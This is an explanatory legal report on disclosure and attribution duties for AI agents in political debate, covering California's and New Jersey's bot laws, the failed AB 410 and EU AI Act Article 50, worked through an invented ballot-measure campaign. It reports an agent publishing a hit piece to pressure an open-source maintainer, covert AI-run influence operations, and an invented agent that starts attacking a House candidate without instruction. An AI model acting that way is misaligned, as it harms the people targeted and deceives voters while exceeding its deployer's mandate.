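# Disclosure and attribution rules for AI agents in political debate

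## Who speaks, who answers for it, and what has to be disclosed

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to choose and carry out steps on its own. In political debate, an agent can open an account, find posts about a tax or a candidate, and write and publish replies, often under a human name. Disclosure rules require someone to tell the audience or a public authority certain facts about such a message. Existing law may require three of them: that the speaker is a machine, who paid for the message, and whether a foreign government is behind it. Attribution means establishing, with evidence, who is behind an account or message.

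The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* surveys the separate bodies of law that impose these duties in the United States. Several states, including California, require operators of automated accounts to identify them as automated. The Federal Election Commission oversees money in federal campaigns, and the Justice Department has charged foreign operatives under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The European Union's AI Act requires AI-generated content to be labelled. Each law applies under different conditions, so an organisation that complies with one may still breach another.

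### How an agent comes to speak in public

The chain starts with a deployer, the person or organisation that sets an agent to work and decides its purpose. The deployer writes a goal in ordinary language, such as winning support for a new bus line among people who complain about traffic. A provider, the company that supplies the AI system, usually runs the model that turns the goal into words. Other software lets the model search, log in and post. The text appears under an account with a name and a picture, and a platform such as X or Facebook distributes it to readers. The deployer may check every post before it goes out, look at a sample afterwards, or read nothing.

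A case from outside politics shows what can happen when the deployer doesn't read what an agent publishes. Early in 2026, an agent named MJ Rathbun offered code to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, and the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. As he recounts in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent then wrote and published an article attacking him, to shame him into accepting the code. The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator rotated it between several models. The Decoder reports that he says he neither commissioned the article nor read it before publication. Only his word supports that, but nothing in the set-up required him to read it.

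Commercial middlemen add a step between AI-generated political content and the people who commission it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a customer that used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites, with more than 250 fake commenting accounts on X to amplify them. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and their politics changed depending on who was paying. Anthropic traced the operation to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, but even with the agency's prompts it could not confirm which clients had commissioned the work.

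Each participant sees a different part of this chain. A provider can see operators use its model to plan a campaign and write the material, but Anthropic says it loses sight of an operation once it is live. A platform sees the posts but not the instructions that produced them. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language model applications, adds integrators, who build the tools and interfaces around a model, and overseers, meaning internal reviewers and outside regulators. It concludes that no single actor has a complete view of the system's behaviour. The deployer knows the purpose and is better placed than anyone else in the chain to check the output, so it is the obvious party to hold to a disclosure duty. Whether it is also legally responsible for words that nobody approved is a harder question.

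Sometimes a model's provider has no control over the agents that use it. A New York Times investigation, reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), describes campaigns by Iran, China and two Israeli companies that used Chinese open models, which anyone can download and modify. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts. In most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told the newspaper that open models can run on private hardware, where no company can shut them down.

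The basic facts of such a campaign can be in dispute. An American official told The New York Times that agents working for IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm, had created thousands of accounts to comment on the Israeli election. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), the firm's co-founder, Maor Sellek, said that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts, of which about 1,000 worked, and handed them to agents as defensive research. In both versions, the company deployed the agents and the agents posted the comments.

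It is unclear how much political speech now comes from agents. Meta finds AI in virtually every influence network it disrupts, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026), and about 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Iranian accounts it removed. But using AI to draft a post is a much smaller step than letting an agent run the account. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a vendor's study of inauthentic Russian and Chinese accounts on X, reports that those accounts halved their post volume during 2024–2026 and that their operators had not widely adopted agents to create new accounts. The vendor could only count accounts it had recognised as inauthentic, so its figures would miss a well-disguised agent. Most likely, AI drafting is routine and fully agent-run campaigns are still fairly new.

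### Agents, scripted bots, chatbots and people

*Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) defines a social media bot as an automated account controlled by a computer program. That definition covers an AI agent's account too, but where a statute defines "bot", the statute's definition governs. Agents differ from scripted bots in who composes the words. The operator of a scripted bot fixes its behaviour in advance, and the repetition reveals that the account is automated. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes a newer arrangement, in which the operator sets a goal and designates a group of agents as a team, and the agents write their own posts, copy what works for their teammates and echo one another. Unlike someone who wrote a script, this operator may not know any of what the agents post. That matters wherever a law has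 a mental element, meaning that liability requires knowledge or intention.

A chatbot that a user opens, such as ChatGPT, answers questions rather than seeking out an audience, but it can still spread political falsehoods. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* recounts that in October 2026 a fake video accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its claims. Users of those tools did not need a notice that they were dealing with a machine, but they were not told that the claims came from a video with links to Russia.

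Campaign texting services look like chatbots but behave more like agents, because the campaign contacts voters first. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that companies train bots to sound like a particular candidate and hold personalised conversations with thousands of voters at once. Aaron Sheeks, whose company Akillion sells such a service, calls the product "a trained AI employee".

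People also post text that an AI wrote for them. Members of parliament do it, and *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) notes that politicians rarely say so. The person has at least chosen to put their name to the words, but that choice can mean little. In *Puppets or partners?*, Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) use the term "cyborg propaganda" for campaigns in which a central app issues a talking point, an AI rewrites it in each supporter's own style, and thousands of verified people post the results from their own accounts. One such product, LogiVote, has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. The posters are human, but the audience is wrong to think they speak independently. This is a form of astroturfing, which means presenting an organised campaign as the spontaneous view of ordinary people. Kunst and colleagues argue that rules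 based on a division between humans and bots cannot cover it, since a citizen approved every post.

### The three disclosures

Machine disclosure means telling people that the speaker is an AI or a bot. The case for it rests partly on people's inability to tell by themselves. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 786 people solved tasks in small groups by text chat, with undisclosed AI agents in some of the groups. When asked afterwards whether each teammate was human, participants identified 31.7% of the AI teammates as AI and mistook 27.6% of the humans for AI. Their d′, the standard measure of how well people tell two things apart, was 0.117, where zero means guessing, and the confidence interval included zero. Software that analysed the conversations could separate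 the two accurately, but people attended to the wrong clues, such as speed and fluency. These judgements came from group chats about shared tasks, and a reader of one short reply on X has less evidence to judge from.

Sponsor disclosure means telling people who paid for a message or controlled it. The notice is called a disclaimer in US election law and an imprint in the United Kingdom. Reporting to a regulator is separate, and can reveal a payment without revealing what the money produced. According to Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026), a summary of Washington Post reporting, 39 congressional candidates reported paying for an OpenAI subscription. A reported subscription fee doesn't identify the messages that the model helped to write.

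The last disclosure concerns the foreign principal, meaning the foreign government, party, company or person for whom someone acts. Location is a poor substitute for this disclosure. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* notes that when X began showing users' locations, several busy accounts with American-sounding names that posted about US politics turned out to be in other countries. But a person abroad may not be acting for anyone else, and a government can hire people who live in the country it wants to influence.

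Disclosing that a machine is speaking, who sponsors it, or which foreign principal is behind it does not disclose the other two. If LKM's 250 commenting accounts had all carried an "AI" label, readers would have known that no person was typing, but not that an advertising agency in France was running the accounts for paying clients. When a texting bot's message names the candidate's committee as its sponsor, the voter still has to guess whether the reply comes from a volunteer or a model. Anthropic found an employee of a Russian state-owned outlet using Claude to write captions and voiceover scripts for broadcast. A viewer who knows that the channel belongs to the Russian state knows the foreign principal, but not that a model wrote the text.

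Sponsor and foreign principal are easy to confuse because both concern the people behind a message. A disclosure can correctly name a local company as the payer without revealing that the company has a foreign client. Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the Central African Republic, broadcast under its own name. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking operator directing its daily output and linked him to Politology, a Russian influence organisation. A notice naming only the station would have been accurate but would have omitted the Russian connection.

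Some AI speakers in politics are openly AI. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), the researcher Renée DiResta describes building an AI writer for Community Notes, the system on X in which users attach corrections to posts and raters with differing views must agree before a note appears. She also reports that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. A platform can therefore deploy AI writers as well as carry their notes, and readers can know that an AI wrote a note without knowing who runs that AI.

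A deployment whose operator makes none of these disclosures is usually called covert. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) uses the word for systems that interact with people "without reliable disclosure of automation or intent". Disclosing intent would mean telling people what a system has been instructed to persuade them of, which goes further than disclosing that it is automated or who is paying for it. Some duties come from contract rather than law. OpenAI's usage policies, for example, require its customers to disclose when people are dealing with an automated system. Such a policy binds only those who use the provider's service, so it doesn't cover an operator running an open model on its own hardware.

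### An invented case

The following case is invented. Its facts stay fixed, so that each set of rules meets the same conduct.

- A non-profit organisation in California deploys one AI agent on 40 social media accounts, all with human names.
- Its instruction is to win support for a local ballot measure, a proposal that voters approve or reject directly.
- The agent posts 300 replies a day across all the accounts, for 30 days. That makes 9,000 posts.
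- Model use costs $6,000. The non-profit spends nothing on ad placement.
- No employee reads the posts.
- From day 12 the agent, without any instruction to do so, also urges people to vote against a candidate for the US House of Representatives. It does this in 1,140 of the posts.

Each account publishes seven or eight replies a day, which a keen human user could match, so volume alone would not reveal that the account is automated. Dividing the $6,000 evenly among all the agent's posts gives a cost of about 67 cents each. Between day 12 and day 30 the agent writes 5,700 posts, and one in five attacks the House candidate. At that rate the attacks cost $760, although nobody at the non-profit decided to spend money on a federal race. Nothing in the facts suggests a foreign principal.

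The question in this case is which rules bind the non-profit, and for which posts. All 9,000 posts are automated and carry human names. Of these, 7,860 concern only a local measure, and 1,140 concern an election to Congress, where federal campaign law applies.

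## United States laws that make bots say they are bots

In the United States, the duty to disclose that an account is automated comes from a handful of state laws. The Regulatory Review calls them the only domestic legal check on automated political accounts. California passed the first in 2018, and New Jersey followed in January 2020. Both laws cover messages about elections as well as sales, but neither requires every bot to carry a label. California's law bans a particular kind of deception, and a deployer can avoid liability by labelling the bot.

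### What California's law prohibits

State Senator Robert Hertzberg wrote the bill, SB 1001, to address politics as much as commerce. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018), an analysis of an early draft, cites Oxford University research on Twitter before the 2016 presidential election, which found that the top 20 accounts were mostly bots or highly automated accounts and averaged more than 1,300 tweets a day. In the invented case, each account posts seven or eight replies a day. The legislators were worried about much cruder bots, although volume is not part of the legal test.

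The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), added sections 17940 to 17943 to the state's Business and Professions Code and took effect on July 1, 2019. A person breaks the law by using a bot to communicate with someone in California online if all of the following are true:

- The account meets the statute's definition of a bot.
- The person intends to mislead the other about the bot's artificial identity.
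- The purpose is to knowingly deceive the other about the content of the communication.
- The aim is to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.
- The person has not disclosed that the account is a bot.

Under the statute, an automated online account counts as a bot if its posts and other actions, or "substantially all" of them, "are not the result of a person". The statute does not explain "substantially all". In *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* (2019), an article for the Association of Business Trial Lawyers, Richard Schwartz suggests that a customer-service account might fall outside the definition if an employee takes over after a few automated exchanges. A political account whose staff write a good share of the posts could fall outside it for the same reason. So could the campaigns that Kunst and colleagues call cyborg propaganda, because a citizen approves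 and publishes each post.

A deployer might also argue that an agent's posts are "the result of a person" because a person gave it the goal. But by that reasoning the definition would cover no bots, since a person also wrote the script for every scripted bot.

Intent to mislead about identity is easier to show. A human name and a photograph of a face are good evidence of it, but forgetting to label an account is not enough.

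The requirement of deception about content is the hardest to apply to political speech. Suppose an agent replies, under a human name, that a new bus line would shorten the drive into town. The reader is wrong about who is speaking, but the claim about traffic may be true or a matter of opinion. If the agent writes that it has taken the bus to work for nine years, the content itself is false. The statute does not define "content of the communication", so a court would have to decide whether a false identity alone makes the content deceptive. The statute lists deception about identity and deception about content as separate requirements, which suggests that a false identity is not enough. *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (DLA Piper, 2026) describes these requirements, in their commercial form, as "facts that may often be hard to prove".

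The last limit is on subject matter. Influencing "a vote in an election" covers ballot measures as well as contests between candidates, but not an agent that presses legislators to pass a bill, or one that stirs up anger about immigration without trying to influence an election. Schwartz points out that automated accounts for earthquake alerts and highway patrol reports are largely unaffected for the same reason.

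Disclosure removes liability if it is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people with whom the bot communicates. The first drafts listed "is a bot" and "auto-generated" as acceptable wording, and required larger or contrasting type for text, a spoken notice at the start of audio, and at least four seconds on screen for video. The Legislature enacted none of that detail. The law firm Akin Gump notes in *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) that the statute does not define "clear and conspicuous", and it refers readers to guidance from the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency. Schwartz thinks that a label in the account's name or biography would probably be enough. For an agent that replies in other people's threads, the name is safer because readers see it beside each reply but would have to open the profile to see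 the biography.

### The 10-million-user threshold

Lawyers have disagreed about whether the ban applies on small websites. Schwartz wrote that the statute covers only bots on social media platforms with 10 million or more users. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *I Am Robot* (2019), treated the threshold as part of an exemption for platforms.

The statute's text supports Perkins Coie's reading. The ban, in section 17941, applies to communication "online", which means on any public-facing website or application. It does not use the term "online platform", which section 17940 defines as a public-facing site or application with at least 10 million monthly US visitors or users for most of the past year. That term matters only in section 17942, which exempts service providers of online platforms, including web hosts and internet providers, from any duty under the law. The ban therefore covers a bot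 on a neighbourhood forum with 500 members.

The confusion probably comes from the drafting history of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018). Before August 24, 2018, the bill defined a bot as an automated account "on an online platform" that mimics a person's account. That day's amendments deleted those words from the definition of a bot and added the 10-million figure to the definition of a platform. Combining the old definition of a bot with the new definition of a platform produces Schwartz's reading.

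Seven years later, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still quoted the superseded wording as existing law in *AB 410* (2025). Legalfina's *Section § 17940*, a copy of the code from April 2026, has the wording that the Legislature enacted.

### Who can enforce it

SB 1001 names no agency to enforce it and sets no penalty. The March 2018 draft would have required platforms with 50 million or more monthly US users to give users a way to report suspected bots, to investigate within 72 hours, and to send the state's attorney general a report every two months. The Legislature dropped those duties before it passed the bill.

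Schwartz considered whether someone deceived by a bot could sue under the law directly. In *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), the California Supreme Court held that this depends on whether the Legislature showed that it intended to allow private suits. Schwartz found no sign of this in the bill's history. The only hint about enforcement was an estimate that investigating and prosecuting violations would cost the state's Department of Justice tens of thousands of dollars, which he took to mean less than one full-time lawyer a year.

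That leaves California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". A breach of another statute can count as the unlawful practice. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee explained in 2018, the attorney general, district attorneys and certain county and city lawyers can sue under it. Private people can sue only if they have suffered an injury and lost money or property. A customer who bought a useless product from a bot may qualify, but a voter who changed their mind usually hasn't lost money or property. Schwartz adds that an ordinary fraud claim would also be difficult for a voter, who would have to prove that they relied on the bot and suffered damage as a result.

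Government lawyers don't have that problem, and according to Perkins Coie, the attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. They would still have to show that the conduct was a business practice. A company that runs bots for paying political clients is plainly in business, but a non-profit organisation campaigning for a ballot measure could argue that it is not.

There is no sign that any public lawyer has tried to enforce the law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025), an analysis of a bill to strengthen the law, mentions no case brought under it. Web searches for lawsuits under section 17941 or the law's popular name, the Bolstering Online Transparency Act, and for reports that the law was never enforced also found no public enforcement action since July 2019. The searches did not cover court dockets, so they could have missed a little-noticed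 case or a private settlement.

### New Jersey's stricter version

New Jersey's bill began with nearly the same text as California's law, including its two tests of intent and its 10-million-user threshold. Andrew Zwicker, a member of the state Assembly, introduced the bill in autumn 2018 and told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) that he opposed "using technology to hide your true intentions". In November 2019 a state Senate committee removed the intent tests and the threshold, as the New Jersey Legislature's marked-up text of the act (2020) shows.

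The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning the use of bots under certain circumstances* (2019) prohibits using a bot to communicate with a person in the state to "solicit support for any candidate, party or public question in an election" without disclosing the bot. The same duty applies to the sale or advertisement of merchandise or real estate. The disclosure must come at the start of the communication. A prosecutor does not have to prove intent to mislead or deception about the content, so an honest deployer who forgets the disclosure is liable.

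New Jersey's definition of a bot also leaves less room for dispute. An account is a bot if all or substantially all of its posts are "not directly generated by a live natural person". A person who only wrote the instruction did not directly generate the post, so the deployer cannot avoid the definition by arguing that they set the original goal. The definition might also cover some accounts whose posts are written by a model and approved by a human, depending on whether pressing "publish" counts as generating a post.

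New Jersey's law also sets its own penalties of $2,500 for the first offence, $5,000 for the second and $10,000 for each one after that. The attorney general can seek an injunction, and the state can recover its costs. The law took effect on July 19, 2020, according to Orrick, a law firm that tracks state AI legislation.

The political part of New Jersey's law applies to soliciting support, so it may not cover a post that only attacks a candidate. In a two-candidate race, a prosecutor could argue that the attack helps the opponent. California's law covers such a post without that argument because its wording is "to influence a vote".

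### Chatbot laws for customers and companions

Most newer state laws on machine disclosure do not concern elections. Maine requires a notice when a bot used in trade or commerce could mislead consumers into thinking it is human. According to DLA Piper, a plaintiff need not prove that the bot misled anyone. Utah requires a seller using generative AI to disclose it when the consumer asks, unless a clear notice has already appeared. New York requires advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", computer-made people who appear to be human actors in visual advertisements. None of these laws applies to the non-profit in the invented case, which sells nothing and posts only text. The Federal Trade Commission's general rule against deception also covers only commerce.

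Other laws cover companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or romantic partner. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists New York's law, in force since November 2025, and California's SB 243, in force since January 2026. Washington's and Oregon's take effect in January 2027. These laws require a notice that the user is talking to an AI, along with safety measures such as referring suicidal users to crisis services. Oregon also lets individuals sue for $1,000 per violation, which California's bot law doesn't. An agent that replies to a stranger's post about a tax is not a companion, so these laws don't require it to disclose that it is an AI. Nebraska and Idaho have passed broader laws on "conversational AI", effective in July 2027, which Orrick places in the same group.

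State laws on deceptive AI election content, such as a fake recording of a candidate, apply whether or not a bot delivers the content.

### AB 410, the attempt to widen California's law

In February 2025, Assembly Member Lori Wilson introduced a bill to fix the weaknesses of the 2018 law. The last version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) kept the old ban and added a duty that applied regardless of intent or subject. Anyone who used a bot "to autonomously communicate with another" would have had to ensure that the bot disclosed that it was a bot when it first communicated with a person, answered truthfully if asked, and did not mislead anyone about its identity.

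The bill also redefined "bot". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's 2025 summary, the new definition covered accounts and applications that a reasonable person could take for human and whose posts were substantially all the output of generative AI. This definition fits AI agents well, but under it the chapter would no longer have covered scripted bots, including through the ban that the Legislature wrote for them in 2018.

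Enforcement would no longer have depended on the Unfair Competition Law. The attorney general, district attorneys, and county and city lawyers could have sued for an injunction or a civil penalty of $1,000 per violation. The text didn't define what counted as a violation.

An early draft of the bill placed the duty to disclose on the bot itself. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that opposed the bill, worried that the wording seemed to treat generative AI somewhat like a person. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection responded with amendments that made the people who develop and deploy bots liable.

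The same amendments narrowed the bill to bots that operate autonomously. The committee's staff wrote that this exempted bots "with some form of human oversight", and compared it with a 2024 law that exempts AI-written messages to patients from its notice requirement if a licensed health care provider has reviewed them. The narrower scope appealed partly for constitutional reasons, because a bot without oversight has a weaker link to any person's protected speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had objected to the bill on First Amendment grounds.

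But the exemption appears in the text only as the word "autonomously", which does not settle whether someone must approve each post or whether reading a sample once a day is enough. The comparison with medicine is also imperfect. A doctor who reviews a message protects the patient from a medical error, but a campaign worker who approves a persuasive reply does not correct the reader's belief that a neighbour wrote it.

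The Assembly passed the bill 77–2 on June 3, 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 13–0 in July, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). Microsoft supported it. In August the Senate Appropriations Committee moved the bill to its suspense file, which is for bills that may cost the state money, and held it there on August 29. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 410* (2025) warned of "unknown, potentially significant costs" to the courts from additional lawsuits, at about $10,500 in staff time for an eight-hour court day. Cost was the only problem the analysis raised, though the committee may have had other reasons for holding the bill.

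*AB 410* (2025), a page in the legislative database of the news organisation CalMatters, shows no action on the bill after that date. The Legislature had until August 31, 2026 to pass ordinary bills in that two-year session, so AB 410 failed and the 2018 law is unchanged.

### The federal push against state AI laws

While California was failing to strengthen its law, the federal government began to challenge state AI regulation in general. In January 2026 the Justice Department created an AI Litigation Task Force to contest state AI laws, and The Regulatory Review says the bot disclosure laws could be among its targets. In March the White House published a legislative framework that opposed creating a federal rulemaking body for AI and left regulation to existing agencies. If the federal government overrode the state bot laws under that framework, no federal duty to disclose political bots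 would replace them.

The Justice Department cannot repeal a state statute; a court must strike it down, or Congress must pass a law that overrides it, which is called preemption. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reported in June that the White House and Congress were negotiating limits on state AI laws in exchange for legislation on children's online safety, but had not agreed on a text. The same month, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording would probably not affect California's and New Jersey's bot laws, which regulate how a person uses an account, not how a company develops a model. A general ban on state AI regulation could override them.

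The state laws that the administration is known to have singled out concern subjects other than bot disclosure. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a federal proposal that mentions Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. In August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view in a case, supporting a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" technology (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026).

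ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were regulating AI more six months after President Trump warned them not to. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to establish a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). For now, deployers have to assume that the bot laws apply to them.

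### The invented case under these laws

The non-profit counts as a "person" in both states, and its 40 accounts are bots because the agent writes every post. Under California law, the human names are strong evidence of intent to mislead about identity. The ballot measure and the House race both involve a vote in an election, so all 9,000 posts meet that part of the test.

The case would probably fail on the question of deception about content, because the non-profit told the agent to win support for the measure, not to lie about it. If the agent invented a life story for one of its accounts, the content would be false, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that the non-profit knowingly aimed at that deception, even though no employee read the posts. An instruction to pose as local residents would make the case much stronger. The non-profit could have avoided the dispute by putting "bot"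 in the names of the 40 accounts.

New Jersey's law has no such requirement, but it protects only people in New Jersey, few of whom will be interested in a local measure in California. The law's text would still apply if the agent replied to a New Jersey resident in support of the measure, because it covers a public question in "an election" and does not limit that to elections in the state. It less clearly covers the 1,140 attacks on the House candidate, since they may not solicit support for anyone.

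AB 410 would have covered the campaign regardless of motive, but the campaign could easily have claimed the exemption for human oversight. One employee spending a minute on each of the 300 daily replies could have approved them all in five hours. Readers would still have seen the same posts under the same human names.

The size of a penalty depends almost entirely on what counts as one violation. The table applies each set of penalties to the whole campaign, assuming that liability is proved and, for New Jersey, that every recipient lives there.

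| What counts as one violation | California, through the Unfair Competition Law (maximum) | New Jersey | AB 410 as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole campaign | $2,500 | $2,500 | $1,000 |
| Each of the 40 accounts | $100,000 | $387,500 | $40,000 |
| Each of the 9,000 posts | $22,500,000 | $89,987,500 | $9,000,000 |

At the lowest count of violations, the penalty is less than half of the $6,000 that the non-profit paid for the model. At the highest, it would bankrupt most non-profits. California's bot law sets no penalty of its own, so it doesn't define a violation. AB 410's duty to disclose arose when the bot first communicated with a person, which suggests counting people rather than posts. The total would then reach $9 million only if each reply went to a different person.

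New Jersey's figures are also uncertain because the act does not specify whether a second offence can occur before a court has ruled on the first. If it cannot, every post in a first lawsuit might cost $2,500, and the highest total would fall from almost $90 million to $22.5 million.

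## Machine disclosure in the European Union and other countries

The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach from the American bot laws. It covers conversations on any subject, not only sales and elections, and a regulator does not have to prove an intent to deceive. It also splits the duty to disclose between the provider and the deployer. The relevant part is Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Its main paragraphs are:

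- **50(1):** providers must design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI.
- **50(2):** providers must mark AI output in a form that machines can detect.
- **50(3):** deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them. This rarely concerns an agent that only reads and writes posts.
- **50(4):** deployers must label deepfakes, and also AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest.
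- **50(5):** all these notices to people must be clear, and must reach them no later than the first interaction or exposure.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the fullest explanation of the Act's transparency obligations. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The cover note, the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, postponed formal adoption until every translation was ready. The Commission's website now describes the guidelines as adopted and offers them in 23 of the EU's 24 official languages.

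### Who counts as a provider or a deployer

A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, which the European Commission takes to mean deciding what to use it for and how. If a campaign group subscribes to a finished agent product and types in a goal, the seller is the provider and the group is the deployer. If the group's own developer connects a model to software that logs in and posts, the group is the deployer and, because it has built a system for its own use, probably has the provider's duties as well.

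Article 50 applies to AI systems, not to the models inside them. The Act exempts much open-source AI, but not systems that fall under Article 50. Someone who releases only an open model therefore has no duty under the article, but someone who builds an agent on it does. In the campaigns that ran on Chinese open models, the operators who had switched off the safeguards would have had this duty.

A company that hires an advertising agency, without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI, is not a deployer and has no duty to label the result. On that reading, LKM, the French agency that ran invented news sites for paying clients, would be a deployer, but its clients probably would not. Platforms that only carry other people's AI content aren't deployers either, though the Commission "strongly encouraged" them to preserve labels.

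Private individuals are exempt from the deployer's duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission seems to have changed its mind about whether this exemption covers political content. The law firm William Fry reported that, under a draft of the guidelines, a deepfake criticising a local politician would not be exempt if someone shared it on social media, because it could influence public debate. The final text exempts deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and spread on social media, with no exception for politics. A citizen who uses an agent to argue about local taxes in their spare time probably has no duty to label its posts, although the company that sold the agent must still comply with Article 50(1).

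### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

The duty in Article 50(1) has four conditions. The system must be an AI system, which excludes simple rule-based replies and so would exclude some of the scripted bots that worried California's legislators in 2018. It must be capable of a two-way exchange. The exchange must be direct, meaning the AI itself communicates with the person. The other party must be human.

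The Commission interprets "exchange" broadly. The AI may start it, and one message and one reply are enough. The guidelines name "AI bots on social networks and media" among the systems covered. The requirement that the interaction be direct is stricter. If a customer-service employee drafts an answer with AI and sends it personally, the customer is dealing with the employee. The possibility of a person stepping in does not remove the duty to disclose, but the duty does not apply if a person properly reviews the message and then sends it. Cyborg propaganda, in which real supporters publish AI-written posts from their own accounts, therefore seems to fall outside Article 50(1).

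The Commission's guidelines ask agents to disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting", while Article 50(1) of the Act mentions only the first. The Commission reasons that people need to know who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for it. If courts agree, an agent replying on X would have to name the organisation behind it as well as disclose that it is a machine, which comes close to a sponsor disclosure. A provider could object that non-binding guidelines cannot add a duty to the Act. It could also object that it doesn't know in advance who its customers will be, although it could design the agent to take a name from the customer's account.

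When providers can't predict whether an agent will interact with people, the Commission expects them to design it to identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely.

The Act does not prescribe wording for the disclosure. The Commission accepts a plain sentence at the start of a chat or a label at the top of an email. In most cases, it considers one prominent notice before the first interaction enough. It rejects hidden metadata, vague words such as "assistant", and notices that appear only in terms and conditions. The agent must also disclose what it is when someone asks. The guidelines do not cover social media biographies, but a notice that people can easily miss is not clear enough. The account name or the reply itself is therefore again the safer place for the disclosure.

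A provider can omit the notice if the use of AI is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a standard from EU consumer law. The Commission would limit this exception to cases that leave almost no doubt, such as a coding assistant that only professional developers can use. The exception is less likely to apply if the AI has a human profile picture, or if its audience includes children, elderly people or others who may find AI harder to recognise, as the audience of almost any public thread does. An agent posting under a human name could not realistically use the exception.

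Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found that an AI label made practically no difference to how persuasive a chatbot was.

### Marking the output

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that detection tools can recognise it as artificial. They don't have to mark source code, very short strings of characters, or the results of standard editing such as spelling correction.

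A deployer cannot treat this hidden mark as its own label, because people must be able to notice a label without special tools. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) compares American and EU policy documents with what the technology can do, and concludes that every method of marking or detecting AI content has important limits. It also cites reports that OpenAI left watermarks out of ChatGPT in 2024, partly because they might have reduced use of the product. Watermarks are particularly hard to detect in a two-sentence reply, because software needs a fair amount of text to reliably find a pattern hidden in the choice of words.

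### Labelling deepfakes and text of public interest

Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes, which can be images, audio or video but not text. The rule might still cover the profile picture of an agent that only writes text. According to the European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a deepfake can show an invented person who could plausibly exist. An AI-generated photograph of an invented neighbour, used on an account presented as hers, appears to meet that test.

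The duty to label text has three conditions:

- Someone has published the text, so that a fairly large and indeterminate number of people can read it. A message in a small closed group is not published.
- The text aims to inform the public. Opinions count as well as facts, but a short text that communicates nothing of substance does not.
- The subject is a matter of public interest. Politics and democratic processes qualify, including local ones.

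The deployer can leave out the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission is much more specific about human oversight than California's AB 410 was. The reviewer needs relevant knowledge of the subject and must at least check the facts. Checking the spelling, or approving posts without engaging with their substance, is not enough. If an AI changes the substance of the text after the review, the deployer loses the exception.

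The Commission expects whoever holds editorial responsibility to publish their identity and contact details somewhere easy to find. An organisation running a covert campaign under invented names could hardly do that without revealing itself. The Act still leaves a gap, because a website's legal notice can satisfy this expectation, and someone reading a single post may never look there.

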